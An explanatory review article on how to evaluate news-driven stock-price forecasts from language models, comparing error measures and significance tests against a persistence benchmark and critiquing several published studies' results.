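| 3 | 30 cents | 2.0075 |
| 5 | 50 cents | 2.0372 |
| 20 | 2 dollars | 2.7568 |

All five forecasts have the same correlation with returns and the same hit rate of 51.6%. The last moves as much from day to day as the stock does, which might look realistic on a chart, but its MSE is 90% higher than the persistence forecast's.

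Language models that forecast prices directly are exposed to this problem. If a model is given news of an earnings beat and adds 2% to a last close of $100, it may have described the usual reaction to such news quite well. But if most of that reaction had happened by the last close, the remaining drift might be 5 cents, and the predicted $2 move would be 40 times too large.

A small constant bias can also cancel the improvement in MSE from a real signal. The signal in the example lowers the MSE from 4.00 to 3.99 squared dollars, but forecasting 10 cents too high on average adds $0.10^2 = 0.01$ back.

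Forecasts can therefore have larger errors than persistence even when the headlines carry a signal. A researcher can often correct the scale by regressing past returns on past forecasts and multiplying new forecasts by the estimated slope, which is $1/k$ on average. But distinguishing that slope from zero takes as much data as detecting the correlation between forecasts and returns, which for a single stock means several years.

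### The Diebold-Mariano test and its low power

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of whether one forecast is more accurate than another in 1995. For each day, the researcher calculates the difference between the two squared errors. With persistence as the benchmark, this is

$$d_t = r_t^2 - (r_t - f_t)^2$$

A positive difference means the model's forecast was closer that day. The null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. The test statistic divides the average difference by its standard error, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

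For an optimally scaled forecast, the average of $d_t$ is $\rho^2\sigma^2$. When the correlation is small, nearly all the variation in $d_t$ comes from the product $2r_tf_t$, whose standard deviation is about $2\rho\sigma^2$. Over $T$ days, the statistic should therefore be around

$$t \approx \frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{2\rho\sigma^2/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{T}}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.05, this statistic reaches 1.96 only after about 6,100 trading days. Testing the correlation itself gives a statistic of about $\rho\sqrt{T}$, which is twice as large and so reaches 1.96 with a quarter of the data.

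| Test on one stock, $\rho = 0.05$ | Days until the expected statistic is 1.96 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano, squared errors | about 6,100 | 24 |
| Hit rate against 50% | about 3,800 | 15 |
| Correlation of forecasts and returns | about 1,540 | 6 |

Even these figures understate the data needed. When the expected statistic is exactly at the threshold, half of all studies will fall below it by chance. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the correlation test needs about 3,100 trading days and the Diebold-Mariano test needs about 12,500, or roughly fifty years.

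Most studies test on a few hundred days. Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to S&P 500 forecasts over 966 days and acknowledge that their test period lacks statistical power. A perfectly scaled forecast with a correlation of 0.05 would reach significance in only about 12% of periods that long. By chance, the same forecast would have a higher MSE than persistence about 35% of the time over one year and about 19% of the time over five years.

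Campbell and Thompson, in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, reached the same conclusion for forecasts of the whole stock market. Even a variable that truly predicts returns, with a stable coefficient, is quite likely to do badly out of sample for a long time.

Daily forecasts of the price several days ahead overlap. If a model forecasts the price ten days ahead each day, consecutive errors share nine days of returns, so 1,000 forecasts contain far less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. The standard error has to allow for this, and the choice of correction can change how often a test gives false alarms. *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis* (Clark and West, 2004) reports simulations of a related test designed to give false alarms 10% of the time. At a horizon of 36 periods, the test gave them 31% of the time with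 one widely used correction and about 10% with another.

### Clark and West's adjustment

A martingale difference is the change from one value of a strict martingale to the next. Clark and West studied testing whether returns are martingale differences by comparing a no-change forecast with a regression. The models are nested, meaning the regression becomes the no-change forecast when its coefficients are zero.

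If returns really are unpredictable, the true coefficients are zero and the two models ought to be equally accurate. But the researcher has to estimate the coefficients, and the estimates are never exactly zero. They make the forecast move for no reason, which raises its error. Averaging $d_t$ over the test period shows the effect:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{persistence}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{model}} = \frac{2}{T}\sum r_t f_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum f_t^2$$

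If returns are unpredictable, the first term averages zero, while the second always counts against the model. In one set of simulations with unpredictable returns, using 120 months of data for each estimate and 144 forecasts, the no-change forecast had a lower MSE than the model 90.3% of the time. A useless model should therefore not be expected to beat the no-change forecast half the time.

Estimation error can easily raise the MSE by more than a real signal lowers it. Clark and West calculate that a model which estimates only an average return from 100 observations has an MSE about 1% higher than the no-change forecast. A correlation of 0.05 lowers the MSE by only 0.25%. In a linear regression, estimation error raises the MSE by a fraction roughly equal to the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, so a model needs about 400 days of training data per coefficient before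 a signal of this size offsets the increase. A network that reads embeddings with hundreds of dimensions has many more weights to estimate, although shrinking the weights towards zero reduces the estimation error.

The adjustment adds back the average squared forecast, which leaves

$$\frac{2}{T}\sum r_t f_t$$

This is the average of $2r_tf_t$, twice the product of each day's return and forecast. It is positive when returns and forecasts tend to have the same sign, especially on days when both are large. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error. The test is one-sided, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

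The adjusted statistic is about $\rho\sqrt{T}$, the same as in a direct correlation test. It does not depend on $k$, because multiplying every forecast by 20 multiplies both the average and its standard error by 20, so the adjustment also removes the scaling problem.

Clark and West simulated predictable exchange rates and tested for the predictability at the 10% level. With 144 forecasts, the adjusted test detected it in 47.9% of the simulations and the unadjusted test in 8.7%. With 240 forecasts, the figures were 60.9% and 8.6%. The unadjusted test therefore detected a real effect less often than a procedure that declared significance at random 10% of the time.

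The adjustment improves the test only by centring the statistic correctly. When Clark and West set each test's critical value to produce false alarms exactly 10% of the time, the two tests detected real predictability about equally often. The earlier formulas explain why. A forecast with standard deviation $\rho\sigma$ gives an unadjusted statistic of about $+\rho\sqrt{T}/2$ if it has signal and $-\rho\sqrt{T}/2$ if it has none. These values are $\rho\sqrt{T}$ apart, as in the adjusted test, but the usual threshold is set as if a useless forecast scored zero, so only half of that distance counts towards detecting signal.

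With real data, raw and adjusted MSE comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Clark and West used a regression on interest rates to predict monthly changes in the US dollar's exchange rate against four currencies. The no-change forecast had a lower MSE than the regression for every currency except the Canadian dollar. After the adjustment, the evidence for predictability was significant at the 5% level for the Canadian dollar and the Swiss franc, even though the regression had the higher MSE for the franc.

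*Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) extended the method to other simple benchmarks, such as a constant average return. In 48 sets of simulations without predictability, the adjusted test had a median false-alarm rate of about 8%, close to the nominal 10%, while the unadjusted test's median was below 1%.

The extension matters for stocks because prices tend to rise. A model that forecasts a gain every day will have a positive average product $r_tf_t$ in a rising market, even if it can't tell good days from bad ones. Testing against the average return instead of zero removes this advantage.

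A significant adjusted statistic is evidence that the model's forecasts contain signal, but they may still be less accurate than using the last price as the forecast. The signal can be useful to a trader who can rescale the forecasts, but the unadjusted errors are the right test of a paper's claim to predict closing prices accurately. The theory behind the adjustment covers nested models, so a comparison between two different language models calls for the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test.

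### Correlations of 0.99 and pooled dollar errors

Some studies report the correlation between predicted and actual prices, which is usually above 0.99. This number measures how far the price wandered during the test period. Suppose the 100-dollar stock drifts between about 60 and 140 dollars over several years, with a standard deviation of 20 dollars around its average, while daily moves have a standard deviation of 2 dollars. The correlation between each close and the next is then about

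$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{2^2}{20^2}} = 0.995$$

Adding a real signal with a correlation of 0.05 to a persistence forecast changes the forecast's correlation with actual closing levels in the fifth decimal place. Even repeating the close from ten days earlier would give a correlation of about 0.95. In the S&P 500 test by Sitaula and Opitz, persistence had a correlation of 0.9973 and all five linear regressions had 0.9971.

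An ordinary $R^2$ calculated on price levels has the same weakness. It compares the model with a constant forecast of the average price over the whole test period, which nobody would use or could have known in advance. In this example, persistence has an $R^2$ of 0.99.

Pooling dollar errors across companies also distorts the results, because it gives expensive stocks more weight. In a test on nine 20-dollar stocks and one 500-dollar stock, all with a daily volatility of 2%, persistence would have an MSE of 0.16 on each 20-dollar stock and 100 on the 500-dollar stock. The 500-dollar stock would account for almost 99% of the pooled MSE and about 74% of the pooled MAE. A model that predicted all nine 20-dollar stocks perfectly would reduce the pooled MSE by only 1.4%. A stock split would also change the pooled errors, even though it doesn't affect percentage returns.

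*News Sentiment Embeddings for Stock Price Forecasting* argues for scaling errors by price because a $5 miss on a $10 stock is worse than a $50 miss on a $500 stock. MSE gives the $50 miss 100 times the weight of the $5 miss, though the paper describes it as treating the two as equivalent. The paper prefers the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the predicted and actual prices. This solves the problem of units, but for errors of 1% or 2% the measure is almost identical to MAPE, so persistence scores as well on it as on MAPE.

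Measuring errors in returns makes low-priced and high-priced stocks comparable, but volatile stocks still dominate the average error. A stock with a daily volatility of 4% contributes four times as much to the MSE as one with 2%, and a few weeks of crisis can add more to it than a quiet year.

### MAE rewards the median, MSE the mean

When returns are normally distributed, MAE and MSE rank forecasts the same way. News can make the distribution lopsided, and then the best forecast under MAE may not be the best under MSE.

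Suppose a stock trades at 100 dollars and the company is rumoured to be a takeover target. There is a 10% chance that a bid arrives tomorrow and the stock rises by 20 dollars, and a 90% chance that no bid arrives and it falls by 1 dollar. The median price tomorrow is 99.00 dollars, and the mean is 101.10 dollars.

| Forecast | Expected MAE | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 99.00 (median) | 2.10 | 44.10 |
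| 100.00 (persistence) | 2.90 | 40.90 |
| 101.10 (mean) | 3.78 | 39.69 |

MAE and MSE rank the three forecasts in opposite order. By MAE, the best forecast is a fall of $1, but an investor who sold the stock short based on that forecast would lose $1.10 on average. A study that uses only MAE could therefore give a better score to a model that ignores the rare events that make news valuable.

MSE matches the investor's interest better than MAE, since profit depends on the average return, but a handful of takeover bids and profit warnings can determine the MSE result for an entire year. For a stock with skewed returns, a researcher should decide before testing whether the model is supposed to forecast the mean or the median, tell the model which one, and use the matching measure.

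### Measures with a benchmark built in

Several measures include the comparison with a simple forecast in their definition. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006. It divides the model's MAE by the MAE of the persistence forecast:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{persistence, training period}}}$$

The original definition of MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of persistence over the training period. If the stock moved by an average of 1.60 dollars a day during training but only 1.20 during the test, persistence has a test MASE of 0.75. A MASE below 1 is evidence of skill only if persistence has a higher MASE over the same test days.

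Theil's U, named after the economist Henri Theil, does the same for the RMSE. In its most useful version,

$$U = \frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{persistence}}}$$

and a value below 1 means that the model was more accurate. An older version with the same name divides the RMSE by the sum of the typical predicted and typical actual price. For a 100-dollar stock with an RMSE of 2 dollars, that gives about 0.01, which looks superb and involves no benchmark at all. A paper that reports Theil's U without a formula leaves its readers guessing.

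Finance researchers mostly use the out-of-sample $R^2$. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar r_t$ is the average of all returns up to the previous period. With a zero forecast in place of the average, it equals $1 - U^2$. For an optimally scaled forecast, that is simply $\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.05 appears as 0.25%.

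The choice of benchmark can make a result of this size appear or disappear. An average estimated from 250 days of a single stock's returns has an MSE about 0.4% higher than a forecast of zero, for the reason Clark and West give. A model that always predicts zero would have an out-of-sample $R^2$ of about 0.4% against that average, which is more than a real signal with a correlation of 0.05 would have against zero. Studies of individual stocks therefore often use zero as the benchmark, while studies of the whole market, with more than a century of data, use the historical average.

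Even the historical average is hard to beat. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the variables that economists had proposed for predicting the US stock market, such as dividend yields and interest rates. According to Campbell and Thompson, the historical average almost always gave a better forecast than these variables did.

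Campbell and Thompson replied that many of the regressions failed because their coefficients were badly estimated. In the early 1930s, for example, stocks were very cheap relative to earnings, but the estimated coefficient linked cheapness to low returns, so the regression forecast losses. Campbell and Thompson then used the same valuation ratios but fixed their coefficients by economic theory instead of estimating them. Every monthly out-of-sample $R^2$ in that group became positive, between 0.24% and 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% without restrictions.

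To judge whether such small numbers matter, Campbell and Thompson compare them with the squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. For an investor who weighs average return against variance, using the forecast raises the average return by a proportion of roughly

$$\frac{R^2}{S^2}$$

where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the market over one period. From 1871 to 2005, the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks was 0.108, so $S^2$ was about 1.2%. A forecast based on smoothed earnings had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.43% and would have raised the average return by about 36%, partly because the investor takes more risk.

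Over a single day, the squared Sharpe ratio is much smaller, about 0.06% for the same market. A daily out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.25% would be more than four times that, so the investor's average return would increase more than fivefold before costs. Campbell and Thompson conclude that large $R^2$ values are too profitable to believe and should make a reader suspect an error. On daily data, even an $R^2$ of 1% is large enough to raise that suspicion.

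A forecast with a negative out-of-sample $R^2$ can still be useful. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, predicted the next day's return on US stocks from past returns, without news. CatBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −0.03% relative to a forecast of zero and got the direction right 51.16% of the time. Yet a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest had an annual Sharpe ratio of 6.39 before trading costs.

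### The information coefficient

Investors who choose among many stocks care more about which will do better than the others than about the exact return of each. The information coefficient measures how well forecasts predict this relative performance. It is the correlation across stocks between the forecasts and the returns that follow, calculated for each day and averaged over all days. Many researchers correlate ranks instead, so that a single stock that doubles overnight cannot dominate the result.

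Neither the scale of the forecasts nor a move that lifts every stock equally affects this measure. The table compares two forecasts with the same information, assuming normally distributed returns and equal volatility in training and testing.

| Measure | Persistence | $\rho = 0.05$, right scale | $\rho = 0.05$, three times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 1 | 0.9987 | 1.0037 |
| Theil's U | 1 | 0.9987 | 1.0037 |
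| Out-of-sample $R^2$ | 0 | 0.25% | −0.75% |
| Information coefficient | undefined | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Persistence has no information coefficient because it forecasts the same return for every stock, so the measure is hard to inflate by copying the last price. The coefficient does not measure the accuracy of a predicted price, so studies should report it alongside the out-of-sample $R^2$.

Testing many stocks at once adds statistical power, but less than the same number of independent forecasts would, because one piece of market or industry news can move hundreds of stocks together. Researchers usually average the results across stocks for each day and then test the series of daily averages, so that 500 forecasts made on the same day do not count as 500 separate pieces of evidence.

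### How a tiny correlation can still pay

A bet on one stock with a correlation of 0.05 is nearly a coin toss. If the investor makes the bet proportional to the forecast, the average profit is about 0.05 times the standard deviation of the profit. But over $N$ independent bets, average profits add up in proportion to $N$, while their standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. The ratio of the two is therefore

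$$\rho\sqrt{N}$$

Richard Grinold called this relationship the fundamental law of active management in 1989, and investors refer to the number of independent bets as breadth.

One bet a day for a year gives an annual Sharpe ratio, before costs, of $0.05 \times \sqrt{252}$, or about 0.8. Ten independent bets a day give $0.05 \times \sqrt{2{,}520}$, or about 2.5, which is several times the 0.37 that Campbell and Thompson report for the US stock market. The annual Sharpe ratio is also roughly the t-statistic that a researcher should expect after one year of testing. The signal that would take six years to detect on one stock could therefore be detected within a year on ten, if the bets were independent.

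They rarely are. A model that misjudges news about interest rates will make the same mistake on every bank. If the profits on $n$ simultaneous bets have an average correlation $c$ with one another, they are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent bets. With a correlation of 0.1, a portfolio of 500 stocks is worth fewer than ten, and adding more stocks can never push the number above ten.

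Trading costs matter just as much. An investor who buys when the forecast is positive and sells short when it is negative would earn about 0.08% per bet with a correlation of 0.05 on stocks with 2% volatility. A cost of 0.1% per bet would cancel that gain, however many bets the investor makes. Rahimikia and colleagues found that every portfolio in their cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio at 40 basis points, the highest trading cost they considered.

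## Studies that report low errors on closing prices

Most studies of closing prices use an ablation, which compares a forecaster that receives headlines with a version that doesn't, and report how much the headlines lower the error. An ablation can show which version was more accurate on the days tested, but not whether either was more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last close. Suppose repeating the last close gives an average error of 1.5%. If adding headlines lowers a network's error from 3% to 2%, the network has improved by a third but is still less accurate than repeating the last close.

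A believable daily signal lowers the error by a fraction of a percent compared with a persistence forecast. When a study reports a fall of 10% or 40%, usually either the model version without news was poor to begin with or the headlines contained information from after the forecast time.

### FinBERT-LSTM and its 98.6% accuracy

Halder used NASDAQ-100 closing prices from October 2020 to September 2022, training on the first 85% of the data and testing on the rest, about 75 trading days. The comparison models were an LSTM without news and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network with no memory.

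| Model | MAE (index points) | MAPE | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, prices only | 218.33 | 1.77% | 98.23% |
| LSTM, prices only | 180.58 | 1.46% | 98.54% |
| FinBERT-LSTM, prices and sentiment | 174.94 | 1.41% | 98.59% |

Adding sentiment lowers the MAE by 5.64 points, or 3.1%. With the index near 12,400, that is about 0.05% of its level. Besides sentiment, the two LSTMs differ in layer sizes and in dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. The model without news has layers of 50, 30 and 20 units and uses dropout, while the one with news has layers of 70, 30 and 10 units and no dropout. Halder ran each model 1,000 times to even out randomness but doesn't report how much the results varied, so a reader can't tell whether 5.64 points is more than the usual difference between two runs.

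Accuracy here means 1 minus MAPE, so a forecast scores zero only if it misses by 100%, for example by predicting that the index will be worthless. Every sensible method misses by only a few percent on average and therefore scores close to 100%. The exact score depends mostly on how volatile the price was. With normally distributed returns, repeating the last close would score about 99.4% on an index with a daily volatility of 0.8% and about 97.6% on a stock with a daily volatility of 3%.

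For the NASDAQ-100 in the summer of 2022, an annual volatility of around 30% is a reasonable assumption, and it implies an average daily move of about 1.5%. By this estimate, persistence would have scored roughly 98.5%, which is close to the scores of both LSTMs. Using the close from ten trading days earlier as the forecast would still have scored about 95%.

*Predicting Stock Prices with FinBERT-LSTM* uses the same definition and reports 95.5% with news and 92.8% without. A MAPE of 4.5% is nearly three times what persistence would give on a stock with 2% daily volatility. The MAE and MAPE are also hard to reconcile. Adding news lowers the MAE by 5%, from 183.36 to 173.67, but the MAPE by 38%, from 7.2% to 4.5%. On a single index, the two should fall by similar proportions. The paper names the NASDAQ-100 as its price data but illustrates the forecasts with eBay shares, so it is unclear which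 prices the errors refer to.

### Six Taiwanese stocks and a frozen language model

Liao and colleagues published a much more elaborate design in March 2026. They trained one model on six Taiwanese electronics companies, including the chipmaker TSMC. The data ran from July 2021 to April 2024, and they kept the last 20% for testing.

A BERT model first turns each article $i$ on day $t$ into an embedding $b_{t,i}$. A pooling step then compresses the day's articles into one vector, a weighted average:

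$$c_t = \sum_i a_i\, b_{t,i}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot b_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{\,w \cdot b_{t,j}}}$$

Training sets the vector $w$, which determines what kind of article gets a large weight. A trained layer converts 20 of the daily vectors and the closing prices into inputs for a frozen LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, and a final trained layer predicts the next closing price.

They tried several ways of giving the pooling step the name of the company whose stock it should forecast. Cross-attentive pooling replaces $w$ with a vector computed from the name, so articles that resemble the name get more weight. Self-attentive pooling keeps $w$ and adds the name to the list of articles. A third variant also encodes the order of the articles. The table gives the average MAE on standardised prices with LLaMA and with the much smaller GPT-2.

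| Inputs | LLaMA | LLaMA, stock named in prompt | GPT-2 | GPT-2, stock named in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.1913 | 0.1932 | 0.1889 | 0.2000 |
| News, name not used in pooling | 0.1874 | 0.1934 | 0.1849 | 0.1725 |
| News, cross-attentive | 0.1830 | 0.1838 | 0.1775 | 0.1704 |
| News, self-attentive | 0.1777 | 0.1870 | 0.1756 | 0.1765 |
| News, self-attentive with order | 0.1936 | 0.1887 | 0.1788 | 0.1752 |

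The main result is a 7.11% fall in the first column, from 0.1913 to 0.1777. News without the company name accounts for only 2.0%. When the prompt names the stock, this version of the news no longer helps LLaMA, and self-attentive pooling lowers the MAE by 3.2% but raises the MSE by 1.0%.

Changes unrelated to news move the error by similar amounts. Naming the stock in GPT-2's prompt raises the price-only error from 0.1889 to 0.2000, or 5.9%. GPT-2 also has the lowest error in the table, with about one eightieth of LLaMA's parameters. Since BERT processes the articles for both models, the larger model's knowledge of language seems to contribute little.

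In the formula for self-attentive pooling, the relative weight of any two articles depends only on $w$ and the articles themselves, so on a given day the articles have the same relative weights for all six stocks. Including the stock's name only mixes in a fixed vector that identifies the stock. Part of the 7.11% may therefore come from telling the model which company it is forecasting, although naming the company in the prompt did not lower the MAE when the model had no news.

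Liao and colleagues repeated the test on 42 US stocks, using tweets instead of articles. With LLaMA, adding text lowered the MAE from 0.1030 to 0.0975. Self-attentive pooling reached 0.0974, so the company name barely reduced the error further. Cross-attentive pooling raised the error to 0.2653, which they attribute to ambiguous ticker symbols such as "F" for Ford. With GPT-2, the best improvement was 1.3%.

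### Converting standardised errors to money

To convert Liao and colleagues' standardised errors back to money, a reader needs only the standard deviation $s$ that they used to scale each stock's price:

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{money}} = s \times \text{MAE}_{\text{standardised}} \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{money}} = s^2 \times \text{MSE}_{\text{standardised}}$$

The paper does not list the standard deviations, so a reader has to assume them. Suppose TSMC trades at 600 Taiwan dollars with a standard deviation of $s = 50$. An MAE of 0.1414, the average for self-attentive pooling over three training runs, is then 7.07 Taiwan dollars, or about 1.2% of the price. If the stock has a daily volatility of 1.5%, its average daily move is 7.18 Taiwan dollars, and persistence would have a standardised MAE of about 0.144. This estimate depends on assumed values, but it lies between the model's errors with and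 without news. Liao and colleagues do not report a persistence forecast, which would show whether their model does better. The only outside models they compare it with are two other networks, and the 56% improvement they report over an LSTM is mainly due to that LSTM's large errors.

Standardising also affects the average across stocks. A stock whose price barely varied in the period used for scaling has a small $s$, so an ordinary daily move becomes a large standardised error. Foxconn's MAE is about 0.5, while the other five stocks have MAEs between 0.09 and 0.19. Foxconn alone contributes about 44% of the six-stock average MAE and 80% of the average MSE.

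### The gain from news and the spread between runs

The random seed determines the weights a network has when training starts. Liao and colleagues trained each version with three seeds, which few studies of this kind do. The table compares the version that uses only prices with the one that uses self-attentive pooling.

| Stock | MAE, prices only | MAE, with news | Reduction | Standard deviation, prices only | Standard deviation, with news |
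|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 0.1502 | 0.1414 | 0.0088 | 0.0099 | 0.0043 |
| MediaTek | 0.1335 | 0.1227 | 0.0108 | 0.0104 | 0.0078 |
| Foxconn | 0.5092 | 0.4927 | 0.0165 | 0.0474 | 0.0138 |
| Realtek | 0.0909 | 0.0853 | 0.0056 | 0.0047 | 0.0023 |
| Novatek | 0.0931 | 0.0894 | 0.0037 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| Delta | 0.1876 | 0.1744 | 0.0132 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |

News lowers the average error for every stock, and the six-stock average falls from 0.1941 to 0.1843, or 5.0%. News without company names lowers it by only 0.8%. With three runs per version, none of the six reductions is statistically significant on its own. The agreement among the stocks is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because one trained model makes all six forecasts and a lucky seed can improve them all. The standard deviations across seeds measure only the randomness of training. Every run used the same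 test days, so they don't show whether the gain would persist in another period.

Liao and colleagues state that their data contain 1,018 trading days, but July 2021 to April 2024 has only 739 weekdays and, after holidays, roughly 690 trading sessions. The whole period has 1,035 calendar days, so the data may include weekends and holidays with the previous close carried forward. In that case, about a third of the "next closes" would simply repeat the last price. Persistence would have no error on those days, so its average error would fall by about a third, and it would probably beat every model in the table.

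### PriceSeer: 110 stocks on one date

PriceSeer (Liang et al., 31 December 2025) tested six commercial models on ten US stocks in each of 11 sectors. The models were GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models, all since superseded. The price histories end in early November 2025, after the models were released, so they could not have memorised the outcomes.

In the ablation, each model received prices alone, prices with real articles, or prices with fake articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the fakes by altering numbers, inventing details and exaggerating the wording of real articles. Liang and colleagues report no persistence forecast, so the last column gives an estimated error for one, $0.798\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$ for a horizon of $h$ days, assuming normal returns and a daily volatility $\sigma$ between 1.5% and 2%.

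| Horizon | Prices only | With real news | With fake news | Persistence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.349% | 2.151% | 2.449% | 2.1–2.8% |
| 5 days | 2.801% | 2.943% | 3.109% | 2.7–3.6% |
| 10 days | 4.822% | 5.556% | 5.242% | 3.8–5.0% |

Real news lowered the error by 8% at three days but raised it by 5% at five days and 15% at ten. Liang and colleagues conclude that news has a short-lived effect on prices. A short-lived effect would explain why the benefit disappears, but not why the forecasts get worse, unless the models extrapolated the news too far.

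Fake articles worsened the ten-day forecasts less than real ones did. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models learn to discount fabricated content over longer horizons, but chance is a simpler explanation, because a model cannot learn between a three-day and a ten-day forecast made from the same information.

Chance can strongly affect these results because the benchmark appears to contain only one forecast date. Its 27,390 data points equal 110 stocks times 249 days, or one price history per stock, and its investment test buys every stock on the date of the last data point. Each stock therefore supplies one outcome per horizon, and the five-day and ten-day outcomes include the three-day one.

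Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so 110 outcomes from one date provide much less evidence than 110 independent tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the direction right for 70% of stocks at three days and 46% at ten days. If the forecasts were independent, the standard error of a hit rate would be about 5 percentage points, and 70% would be strong evidence of skill. If correct calls have an average correlation of only 0.1 across stocks, 110 forecasts provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. The standard error is then about 16 points, and 70% is only 1.2 standard errors above 50%. A model that leaned towards predicting gains just before three good days in the market would produce the same result.

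Testing six models doesn't help, since all six forecast the same 110 outcomes. Repeating the test on a hundred separate dates would provide much more evidence than adding another thousand stocks.

The models also rank differently by error than by hit rate. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest average error at all three horizons but the highest hit rate at ten days, 59%. It may have predicted larger moves than the other models, which raises the error whenever the direction is wrong.

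Liang and colleagues interpret the differences in error between sectors as differences in predictability. Claude's three-day error was 0.62% for makers of everyday consumer goods and 4.13% for healthcare. But repeating the last price would probably produce a similar ranking, because stocks move less in some sectors than in others. Only the error relative to this persistence forecast could show which sectors the models forecast well.

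### Large gains from poor starting points

Tak and Pele (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stock Prediction*, prompted LLaMA models with 15 past closes of ten assets, mostly stock indices, from January to November 2024. They used the median of 1,000 generated answers as each forecast and compared the results with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors. Adding headlines lowered the RMSE of an 8-billion-parameter model by 9% to 24% on nine of the ten assets, but raised it by 7% on the S&P 500.

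| Asset | RMSE, prices only | RMSE, with headlines | RMSE, ARIMA | Correlation of sentiment with same-day return | With next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOXX Europe 600 | 5.40 | 4.12 | 4.92 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| FTSE 100 | 73.6 | 58.3 | 68.5 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Nikkei 225 | 940.7 | 840.3 | 715.7 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Alphabet | 5.16 | 4.36 | 3.81 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| S&P 500 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 53.6 | – | – |

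The headlines came from the same day as the close the model had to predict, so some may have reported that day's market move, which could have helped the forecast. In the table, sentiment on the FTSE 100 had a correlation of 0.63 with the same day's return, enough for a well-scaled forecast to have an RMSE 22% below that of persistence. Headlines improved forecasts most for the STOXX Europe 600 and the FTSE 100, which also had the highest same-day correlations. Correlations with the next day's return, which a real forecast would have to rely on, are much lower.

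Even with this advantage, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than ARIMA on seven of the ten assets. A 70-billion-parameter model given the same headlines did better than ARIMA on all ten, but Tak and Pele did not test it without headlines, so it is unclear whether the news or the larger model made the difference. The larger model's RMSE on the S&P 500 was 49.2 points. If the index stood at about 5,400 with a daily volatility of 0.8%, repeating the last close would have had an RMSE of about 43 points.

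Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Impact of LLMs News Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction*, ran a more careful ablation. They trained four kinds of forecasting network on five large US stocks, with and without sentiment scores from more than 96,000 news items, and repeated every run with ten seeds. The networks predicted the ratio of the next closing price to the current one, so they could not score well just by learning the price level.

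| Network | MAE without news | MAE with news (range over six sentiment methods) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.032 | 0.033–0.034 |
| tPatchGNN | 0.170 | 0.175–0.179 |
| PatchTST | 0.391 | 0.205–0.251 |
| TimesNet | 0.483 | 0.254–0.337 |

News nearly halved the errors of the two worst networks and slightly raised those of the two best. The best network without news was still far more accurate than either of the two worst with news. The units of the errors are uncertain because the researchers rescaled their data before training, but they also report a relative squared error. By the usual definition, a value above 1 means that a forecast is less accurate than predicting the average outcome every day. The lowest value in the study is 2.07, for the LSTM without news. Since the average daily return is close to zero, every network was probably less accurate than a persistence forecast as well.

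Results from a single volatile stock can vary widely. Akusta (2025), in *Integrating market sentiments for stock price prediction*, forecast Nvidia's price from January 2023 to March 2024 using sentiment scores for 9,400 headlines. The scores came from FinBERT and TextBlob, a general-purpose sentiment tool. Akusta tested a bidirectional LSTM on the whole period, then trained separate networks for three market phases. A bidirectional LSTM reads each window of prices forwards and backwards.

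| Test MAE (dollars) | Prices only | With FinBERT | With TextBlob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 48.29 | 37.56 | 30.19 |
| First rising phase | 12.22 | 19.33 | 12.63 |
| Flat phase | 13.40 | 3.63 | 1.11 |
| Strong rising phase | 40.64 | 79.85 | 108.90 |

TextBlob lowers the error by 37% over the whole period but multiplies it by more than 2.5 in the strong rising phase. Nvidia closed below 1,000 dollars throughout, so with a daily volatility of 3%, its average daily move was at most about 24 dollars. All the errors for the whole period are larger than that.

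The error of 1.11 dollars in the flat phase is suspiciously low. Even for a 300-dollar stock with 2% daily volatility, repeating the last close would miss by almost 5 dollars on average. A well-scaled forecast would need a correlation of about 0.97 with the next price change to reach 1.11 dollars. Akusta reports shuffling the days before splitting them into training and test sets. This can put training days on both sides of a test day and reveal its approximate price. The data also contain 390 daily records for a period with only 325 weekdays.

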